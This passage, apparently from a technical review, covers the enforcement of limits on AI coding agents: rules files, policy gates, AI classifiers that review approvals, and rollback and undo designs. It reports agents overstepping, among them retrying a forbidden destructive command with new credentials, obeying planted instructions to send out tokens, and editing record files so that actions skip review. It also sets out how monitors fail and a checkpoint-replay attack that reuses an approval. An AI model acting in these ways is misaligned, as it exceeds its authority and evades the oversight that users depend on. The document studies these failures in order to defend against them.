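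Developers can easily mistake a written instruction for an enforced control. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and has a separate "deny" setting that blocks an action before it runs. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files and looked for built-in controls that could enforce the security rules in them. Only 4% to 16% of the rules had one, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule's wording. These percentages cover only the rules the search found, which were about two thirds of those in the files. A developer who writes such a rule isn't told whether any control will enforce it.

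### A rules file and a gate

An experiment from October 2026 set out to compare the two directly. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents small programming jobs in which a forbidden shortcut was available. There were four kinds of temptation:

- an internal address marked "do not use", which would finish the job after the proper one had refused
- a destructive command, with a powerful access token lying in a file the job did not need
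- an instruction, planted in material the agent had to read, to send its token to another address
- a recommendation to install an invented software package

Three agents faced all four temptations: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Some runs had no rules file, some had a page of rules that included one about the shortcut, and some had a neutral page of similar length. The agents' usual permission prompts were off. For the first three temptations, Dhuri also built a gate between the agent and a mock service. It checked each request against a fixed list, without using a model, then blocked forbidden requests and logged them where the agent could not change the record.

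Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate. They made 11 forbidden requests, and the gate blocked every one. Three of the five runs had no rules file. In one of the two with a rules file, the agent sent seven requests to the destructive command, trying different methods and credentials after each refusal.

Without a gate, agents with the neutral page crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. Two sent the token to the planted address, one used the forbidden route, and one added the invented package. Forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7 of 45 runs, whether or not they succeeded. OpenCode was responsible for six of those seven and for all five attempts behind the gate, so the figures mostly reflect one agent's behavior.

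The experiment cannot show whether the rules changed what agents did at these boundaries. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but a script error meant they ran only with it. One hint that the rules had an effect is that OpenCode used the token it had found in all five runs without a file, but with the rules it tried only once, and the gate stopped it. The gate's perfect record is also less impressive than it looks, because Dhuri knew the forbidden requests in advance and wrote the list to match. An agent with broad access can take actions that no such list contains.

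Rules files can change how agents behave, for better or worse. On ordinary programming tasks, Codex CLI passed 99.0% of hidden tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it, because it applied a rule about repeated payment requests more widely than the tasks called for. The other three agents in that part of the study barely changed. In an experiment by Xu and Wu on outdated instruction files, which Dhuri also cites, one added sentence raised the share of choices in which agents followed the current code instead of the file from 4.2% to 91.4%. A lock would also have to hold in the remaining 8.6%.

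### Systems that enforce rules

Several research groups have built general tools for turning written rules into gates. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent or run a preset action. It can instead prompt the model to reconsider, but that leaves the decision with the agent.

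Researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. Another 58 did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for, which leaves at most 31 misses and a catch rate of at least 91%. Most of the misses involved code that could leak secrets indirectly, such as through its timing. A flag did not automatically block the code. The researchers inspected each flagged program and let 58 run because the code seemed harmless.

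Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from the risk descriptions in the same test set, so 91% probably overstates how well they would work on new cases. OpenAI's o1 model wrote its own rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, and they caught 87% of the rest. In a separate test with household robot tasks, hand-written rules prevented every hazardous action, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One of those rules lets the robot pour water only onto things on an approved list, such as houseplants. Like a track circuit, the rule blocks an action unless there is positive evidence that it is safe, which may be why some safe tasks also failed.

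AgentSpec checks each action as it comes up. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of actions. For example, a rule can require that before an agent opens an order, it has successfully looked up the customer's identity and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C keeps a record of every call. When the model proposes another, a logic solver checks whether adding it to the record would break a rule. If it would, the model has to produce a different call, and after a set number of failures the system issues a harmless error instead.

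Kamath and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on the same customer-service tasks. Agents running on three small open-weight models followed the policy in 38% of runs without enforcement, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. They attribute part of the gap to the fact that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to information in the company's database, such as who owns an order. With the largest of the three models, Agent-C's stricter checking increased the average task time from 333 seconds without enforcement to 480 seconds.

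Both systems need somebody to write the rules. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) asked how many rules ordinary code can enforce. Only seven of the 80 agent safety tests they reviewed stated rules precise enough to verify. One of the others just told agents not to fulfil "anything unsafe". They then analysed the policies of customer-service agents, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. AI models had written most of the medical-records policy. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Only five of the 93 needed complex methods such as tracking the order of actions. Most of the rest needed only a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

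Hong and colleagues built these checks and compared agents with and without them. The table shows their results alongside Agent-C's. With enforcement, no run broke a rule that the system covered.

| Test | Model | Runs that broke a rule without enforcement | Task success without enforcement | Task success with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop (Kamath and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 77% | 80% |
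| Shop (Kamath and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 8% | 71% | 74% |
| Airline (Kamath and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 42% | 44% |
| Airline (Kamath and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 29% | 38% | 43% |
| Airline (Hong and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline (Hong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant (Hong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records (Hong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

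The systems had no violations because they reject every call that breaks an encoded rule, but a wrongly encoded rule would not show up in that count. The success rates are more informative, because a gate that blocks actions could easily stop agents from finishing their work. Success rose in every row, although the rise in Hong and colleagues' two airline tests could be due to chance. One suggested explanation is that a refusal with an explanation lets the agent correct itself instead of finishing with a wrong result. Preventing violations can also raise Kamath and colleagues' scores directly, because they count a task as successful only if the agent kept to the policy.

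Unlike Kang and colleagues' search program, which often lowered success on similar tasks, these rules block only what the company's policy already forbids.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably break fewer of the rules in their prompts. GPT-5 broke them in 20% of airline runs, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. But pressure from users can undo much of that progress. In shop tasks where the customer was trying to get around the policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke it in 13 of 17 and completed the harmful request in five. With Agent-C, it didn't break the policy or complete the harmful request in any of the 17 tasks.

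Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, object that systems of this kind check whether an action fits the user's intentions and the policy, but not whether the surroundings are safe to act in. On a railway, that would mean checking the table of conflicting routes without checking for a train on the track. The objection is strongest for robots. In software, the line between checking policy and checking surroundings is less clear, because Agent-C looks up facts such as the original payment method before it allows a refund. However, none of these tests had several agents changing the same records, so they give little evidence about whether such systems can keep a condition true after checking it.

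The requirements that code could not enforce mostly concern tone, made-up information or common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to judge what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that code can enforce, which blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule would still block the tool if a customer wrote "I want my money back". Handling that request properly requires a reviewer, either a person or another model.

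## Human and automated reviewers at the approval step

Fixed rules can't settle whether "clean up my old branches" allows an agent to delete branches on a server that other people use, so a reviewer has to judge what the user meant. Until early 2026, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex left most such decisions to the user, who approved or denied commands one at a time. Both now offer a second AI model as the reviewer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), as of 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan used the AI reviewer by default.

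### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic calls the arrangement auto mode, and many tool calls never reach the reviewer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that calls pass immediately if they only read or search, or if they match a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter. Edits to files inside the project folder also pass, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Anthropic's documentation excludes certain protected paths from this automatic approval.

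Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external services and edits outside the project folder, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the call. The classifier first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block when in doubt. If that answer is "block", it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

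The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. It removes the results of tool calls because attackers can plant instructions in them. But these removals also hide useful evidence. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

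The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block, including mass deletion, switching off logs and sending internal data outside. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It should, for example, stop an agent that hits a login error and starts searching configuration files for other tokens. The agent at PocketOS did much the same, but it was running in Cursor, and auto mode was not involved.

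A blocked agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to a person. In an unattended run, the program stops instead.

### Review at the edge of a sandbox

Codex starts in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where the agent can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands, but cannot use the network. The agent needs no approval for anything the sandbox allows. To act outside it, the agent must ask for approval, and under Auto-review a separate agent answers in place of the user.

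*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests, and someone who approved every one without reading it would have disagreed with the automated reviewer only seven times.

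This reviewer can draw on more information than Anthropic's. According to the product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and can run its own read-only checks. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, interrupt the agent's turn. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still deny it.

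In tests on synthetic cases of overeager agents, which take more initiative than the user wanted, Auto-review caught 90.3% of the dangerous actions. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. It therefore seldom blocks requests that users would approve, but its approvals weren't necessarily right, since the users may have approved the requests without checking them carefully.

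The sandbox has an advantage over any reviewer, because it keeps the agent off the network even if every model involved makes a mistake. But the agent can still do damage inside the sandbox without needing approval, such as overwriting a week of unsaved work in a folder it is allowed to edit.

An earlier design kept the final decision with a person. In Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The system always asks the user before an action labelled "always", such as uploading a file, and never before one labelled "never", such as scrolling a page. For a "maybe" action such as clicking a button, which might open a menu or place an order, a model judges whether the user needs to approve it.

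### Errors about consent

In March 2026 Anthropic published test results for its classifier. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from employees' everyday work. It let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

Used alone, the quick first stage blocked 8.5% of everyday calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the more careful second stage meant that far fewer everyday calls were blocked, but it more than doubled the miss rate.

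With nine misses in only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the branch's history on the server. The user asked for a clean-up but didn't mention overwriting anything. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

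Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't help with this kind of error, because a force-push may be equally hard to undo whether or not the user wanted it.

### What people catch

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's March figures. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Measuring their attention requires slipping in, among the ordinary commands, one that any careful reader would refuse.

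Anthropic reported such a test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work in an environment set up for the test. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The firm recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

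The testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only six that it let through. The testers also got worse as they saw more prompts, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue, the usual name for this decline, explains only part of the result. Even the fresh testers missed about 83%. Either they were not reading the prompts from the start, or they read them and did not understand what the commands would do, and shorter sessions would not help with either problem.

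Such an approval does little to reduce risk. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and reviewers approve every safe command along with 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. Then about one in 116 approved commands is still dangerous, compared with one in 100 before review. If the reviewer misses only 11% of the dangerous commands, the figure falls to about one in 900. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm a missed command could do.

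Many users have turned off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

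Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One person had permanently approved a command that launches a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off. While auto mode is on, it suspends very broad approval rules, so the classifier checks the commands they would have allowed. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will never be complete.

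Users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single permission requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because users often reject a plan just to ask for changes, and a plan gives them more to disagree with. But the difference suggests that the same users will push back when they can answer the question they're asked.

### How far to trust the comparison

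Anthropic designed the study, sells the product that performed better, and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. An independent replication would be stronger evidence. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small biases in the design to explain.

The testers are a bigger worry. They had nothing of their own at stake, so a developer whose company's only database is at risk might read more carefully than they did. But a developer who has approved similar commands for months might read less carefully.

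Evidence from real work supports the study's finding but is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who prefer manual approval may do different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall.

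The study also counted only the dangerous commands that were caught. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% is meaningful only if the rate of false blocks is low, and that rate comes from a different test. A clearly dangerous command unrelated to the task is also probably easy for the classifier to catch, because nothing the user has said could be mistaken for consent.

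Outside firms have tested harder cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents through instructions planted in what they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off, so most of the protection came from the models rather than the gate.

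### An outside stress test

The worst result comes from ordinary requests with vague limits. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of clean-up work: cancelling jobs, restarting services, deleting stored files and deleting old branches. A typical prompt asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where similarly named jobs belong to other people. For each prompt, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch.

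In an April 2026 test that ran the prompts through auto mode, the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the answer key allowed, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81%.

The classifier did not check 51 of those 115 because they were edits to files inside the project. The test systems kept their records in such files. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting a stored object, it edited the list of objects instead. Anthropic lets edits pass because users can check them through version control, but that reason is weaker when changing a file changes a live system, which is how many companies manage their servers.

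The classifier also did badly on the actions it did check. It missed 64 of the 91 out-of-bounds actions (70%) and blocked 32% of the allowed ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

Ji and colleagues say their 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Another AI model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

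By November the products had changed. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-bounds actions, or 54%. This figure should be compared with the earlier 70%, since both leave out the edits that skip review.

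That apparent progress is uncertain because there were only 24 actions, and when the researchers reran the classifier on them, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another. The fall from 91 out-of-bounds actions to 24 may matter more, because it suggests that the newer agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, oversteps less often, although the two teams labelled actions differently. Codex's reviewer missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%.

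### Limits that nobody stated

Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions across the three products broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user had asked it to delete old files without saying whose. No reviewer could have known such rules, so the high miss rates in both studies partly reflect how little the users had said.

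The researchers next added one sentence to each request to state its limits, such as that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to a named user and project. They put the recorded actions to the reviewers again:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds actions missed, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Out-of-bounds actions missed, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
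| Allowed actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Allowed actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas just making a reviewer stricter rarely reduces both. The agents also improved, and none attempted an out-of-bounds action in 384 new runs with the limits stated. However, the sentences stating these limits came from the answer key, and a real user may not think of the limit that matters. An organisation can write down some limits once for everyone. For example, Anthropic's settings let an organisation list the code repositories, storage and web domains it trusts.

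Switching to a more capable model did not make the reviewers more reliable. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from ten to one of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. Blocking is the right response to a failed check, but false blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

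Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier to protect against planted instructions, but reviewers who know the limits may need those results to apply them. For example, a command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, and its owner appears in an earlier result. In tests that used the same procedure for several models, reviewers who knew the limits missed 60% of out-of-bounds cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. It might be safer for the gate to look up the owner itself than to show reviewers the tool results.

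Codex's reviewer rates separately how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 out-of-bounds actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk, yet approved 16 of them. For 15 of those 16, it mentioned in its explanation that the action was reversible or small. But being able to restore a colleague's file doesn't give an agent permission to delete it. A gate should check permission separately and use reversibility only to decide how much further checking an action needs.

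### Making an approval informative

Neither vendor claims its reviewer is sufficient for the highest stage. In its March account, Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in its August announcement it still advises users to review such changes themselves. OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Its testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

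The people in the tester study, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, were answering a stream of routine prompts. Their low catch rate seems to be a reason not to send people the most dangerous commands, as this advice recommends, but reviewing two requests a week, each with its consequences spelled out, is a different task. None of these studies measured how well people do that task, though they offer some guidance on how to set it up.

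It helps to keep approval requests rare. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can freely edit files in the user's project but must always ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Agents also need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because some files there control their permissions. OpenAI recommends reducing the number of requests by widening the sandbox slightly or by allowing specific commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, rather than every command that starts with "python".

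A whole plan is easier to judge than a single step. Magentic-UI shows its plan before it acts, and the user can edit the steps and must accept them. Someone who wants a laptop charger from the manufacturer can correct a plan to buy it elsewhere before the agent opens a page. If the agent later has to change course, it needs approval for the new plan. But accepting a plan shouldn't count as consent to every command that follows, because a plan to "remove old data" doesn't specify which data. Treating it as consent caused most of the misses in Anthropic's March test.

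The request should also state what the action will do, which the command itself often doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a standard command that deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file it reads. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a container with no network access and records what changes. A model then reviews a short report of the effects. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and otherwise restores the container to its earlier state.

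The test used 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly destroyed a file, each paired with a safe task that used the same command. With a report of the command's observed effects, the reviewer blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the safe ones. The same model blocked 61.8% of the safe ones without a report, and the same share when a model predicted the effects instead of observing them. In a larger set of tests, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record.

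These tests used a model as the reviewer, so they don't show whether people would read the reports or use them well. Caper also can't rehearse an action whose effect lies outside the container, such as a payment or an email.

In the customer-table example, an ordinary prompt before the agent drops the old table would show one line of database code. A better request might read:

> Delete the old customer table? A test restore this morning recovered all 40,000 rows. The application last used the table eight days ago. After deletion, only an administrator can bring it back, which takes about 20 minutes. The backup will be kept for 30 days.

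A reviewer who knows that the accounts department runs a report from that table once a month now has a reason to refuse.

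## Undo, delay and limits that keep an action reversible for longer

A reviewer can make the wrong decision even when the approval request is well written. Suppose the reviewer approves deleting the old customer table, and the accounts department complains three weeks later. If the database only hid the table and scheduled the erasure for later, somebody can bring it back in seconds, whereas an immediate erasure would mean restoring a backup. Techniques like this move an action to a lower stage or postpone its commit point, so that a wrong decision does less damage, but they don't improve the decision at the gate. Most of them come from databases and software operations and are older than AI agents.

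### Rehearsals and snapshots

A rehearsal on a copy, like Caper's trial runs in a container, lets the gate check what a command would change before it runs on the live system. The rehearsal can mislead if the copy differs from the live system. Restructuring a table may take three seconds on a copy that nobody is using, yet lock customers out for minutes on the live database, where the command has to wait for their transactions to finish. The live data also keeps changing, so a rehearsal from last week may no longer predict what the command will do.

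Before running an action that changes the live system, the harness can save a snapshot of the current state where the agent cannot reach it. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a personal agent that does this before it overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration. A user can restore the earlier state with a command. By default, the system keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days.

An agent can easily edit 100 files in an afternoon. If the system discards the oldest snapshots first, the copy of an important file may be gone by evening. Fokou also acknowledges that the system doesn't inspect the contents of scripts before running them, so it may not know which files to copy before a script deletes them.

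In Fokou's tests, the system's default settings blocked 277 of 280 harmful actions. But Fokou reports no test that restored a snapshot after a harmful action got through. A snapshot can be incomplete or take two days to load, and an operator finds this out only by restoring it.

The snapshot also has to survive the mistake it is meant to repair. At PocketOS, one token could delete both the data and the backups stored with it. Keeping the backups in a second account that the agent's credentials cannot access would prevent that.

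### Compensating for steps in reverse order

Restoring a snapshot also erases whatever other people have changed since, as in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests. Locking the data until the job is finished avoids this, but a job that runs for hours would keep everyone else waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into short transactions, each with a compensating transaction that reverses its effect. If all *n* steps succeed, the database runs

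T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

If the job fails after step *j*, it runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A saga's compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Each compensation undoes its step's effect but doesn't necessarily restore the old data. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations, a saga adds one, and two other customers then book. Cancelling the saga's seat should leave 82 reservations, whereas restoring the old count of 80 would lose the other two customers' bookings.

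The drawback of releasing the locks early is that others can see a half-finished job. An airline might turn a customer away because the saga is holding the last seat, then get the seat back a minute later when the saga is undone.

Compensation also has to work after a crash, when the program containing its code may be gone. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing each compensating program in the database before the corresponding step commits. Similarly, a way to cancel a booking should exist before an agent makes the booking. The agent also needs permission to cancel, so in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a rule that authorises an action also authorises its compensation.

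Some steps have no compensating action that can undo them. In *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a machine dispensing cash, and say that such a step must come last, after everything that could fail has succeeded. A job with two such steps must be split into two jobs. The researchers estimate that error handling makes up 90% of the code in workflow applications. Much of the difficulty comes from changes other people make before the undo runs. If a job updates every employee in the toy department and then fails, the undo must skip anyone who joined the department after the update.

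*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to agents. In its main example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne in five steps: a flight, a hotel, a train, a second hotel and the flight home. Each booking has a matching cancellation, with whatever fee the provider charges, and a separate agent checks the running total against a $5,000 budget. If the Cologne hotel is full, the basic saga cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order, which could be expensive. Garcia-Molina and Salem's original design includes save points, which let a saga go back only part of the way, so the agents could keep the flight and the Berlin hotel and replan the rest.

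Chang and Geng's tests provide little evidence of how well this works. They used four planning problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, with no real bookings to cancel. In one, an accident near the airport at 1 p.m. triples travel times. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at about that time, although the original schedule had him arriving there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed steps, which should prevent that kind of error. But Chang and Geng compare individual cases and report no rate of successful recovery. Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of the approach on customer-service tasks, and average scores rose in only seven of 18 combinations of model and domain.

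### An agent that undoes failed repairs

Better evidence comes from cloud computing. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a group of agents that repair failing cloud services. One agent detects a failure, a second diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it made things worse.

The system records the starting state, and the repair agent may then run up to 20 commands while no other agent can change anything. Afterwards the system calculates the severity μ of the new state *s*:

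μ(*s*) = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × breaches of service agreements + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and a total outage counts as infinitely severe. If severity is no higher than before, the repair stands. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the listed changes, starting with the latest. In one example, severity rises from 15 to 30 after the agent installs a faulty software image, and the undo brings it back to 15.

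This guarantee depends on an exact undo, so the tools block commands that lack one or replace them with recoverable actions. When an agent tries to delete a file, for example, the tool moves it to a backup volume.

Running on GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo failed attempts and retry. It solved three when it could retry without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt. Retrying alone therefore helped little, probably because each new attempt had to deal with the damage from the last. Thirteen problems is a small sample, and GPT-4o is an old model. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved eight problems by restarting components. This worked because the simulated faults disappeared on restart, whereas many real faults would come back.

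The severity score also misses some kinds of harm. A repair that lost customer records would pass if it triggered no alert. And the guarantee covers the state before and after a repair, but not the time in between. In the faulty-image example, the agent first shut down every running copy of the service. The undo restored the service, but customers would still have had an outage.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research, reports that the evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. It lists only one study of such applications in production.

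### Restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Many agent frameworks can save an agent's state at a checkpoint and restore it after a crash. This recovers the agent's memory but doesn't undo its actions in other systems.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can cost money. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a random reference number, and the bank transfers the money. The agent then contacts a receipt service controlled by Bob, whose malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no memory of paying and pays again with a new reference number. The bank detects duplicates by reference number, so it accepts the second payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

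The researchers tried this with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. An ordinary program would usually avoid this by resending the identical request, but a language model writes a new one.

A used approval can become usable again in the same way. In a second attack, a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a malicious employee rewinds the agent to when it still held the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The attack worked both times when the approval service checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the service kept its own list of used tokens.

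Zheng and colleagues propose a log, kept outside the agent, of every irreversible action. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. If the request repeated an earlier payment, the agent would get the recorded reply and no money would move. If the recipient had changed, the system would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. The researchers had not built this system when they described it, and the second model could misjudge a request.

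A simpler protection for payments is to have the harness create the reference number itself, store it where a restore cannot change it, and reuse it for every attempt at the same payment. This works only if the bank rejects repeated numbers. Stonebraker and colleagues point out that when an outside service offers no such guarantee, a lost reply can leave the sender unable to tell whether the payment went through, and a person may have to find out.

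Zheng and colleagues found reports of related problems in all 12 frameworks they surveyed, including one that sent emails twice. Some newer systems, which *Safe to Resume?* (2026) reviews, restore an agent's files and running programs along with its memory. That keeps one computer consistent but doesn't reverse changes to the bank's records, which are on another. The rollback screen in *Task-State Governance* (2026) at least marks the steps it cannot reverse before the user confirms. Of the 435 works on long-running agents in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 offer any way to roll back.

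### Deletion after a delay

When an agent asks to delete something, the system can hide it, tell its owner, and erase it only when a timer runs out. Until then, anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion. Railway uses a 48-hour delay of this kind.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the loss in time. Two days is enough for a production database, because customers complain within minutes. It is too short for the old customer table if the accounts department uses it only for a monthly report. With a delay of five weeks, somebody would notice the report failing while the table still existed. The agent must also be unable to shorten the timer or empty the bin early.

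A delay can also give time to stop a disclosure. For example, an email can wait in a queue for 30 minutes, during which the sender can withdraw it. Delay doesn't help once the information is out, although the owner of a leaked password can change it so that the leaked one no longer works.

### Release to a few people first

Some actions, such as a software update or the email to 40,000 customers, affect thousands of people at once. The operator can start with a small random group, wait, check for problems, and continue only if there are none. The action is still irreversible for the first group, but the operator can stop before it reaches everyone else.

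How much the first group reveals depends on its size. If a fault affects a share *p* of recipients, the chance that a random group of *n* includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the email shows the wrong address to one customer in 200. A first batch of 100 would have a 39% chance of including an affected customer, and a batch of 400 would have an 87% chance. If only one in ten affected customers reports the error, the chance of hearing about it from the batch of 400 falls to 18%. Checking those 400 emails against the database would be more reliable than waiting for complaints.

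The group must also be random. The first 400 customers by account number are probably the oldest accounts, so a fault in the records of recent customers would not show up among them.

### Caps on amount and rate

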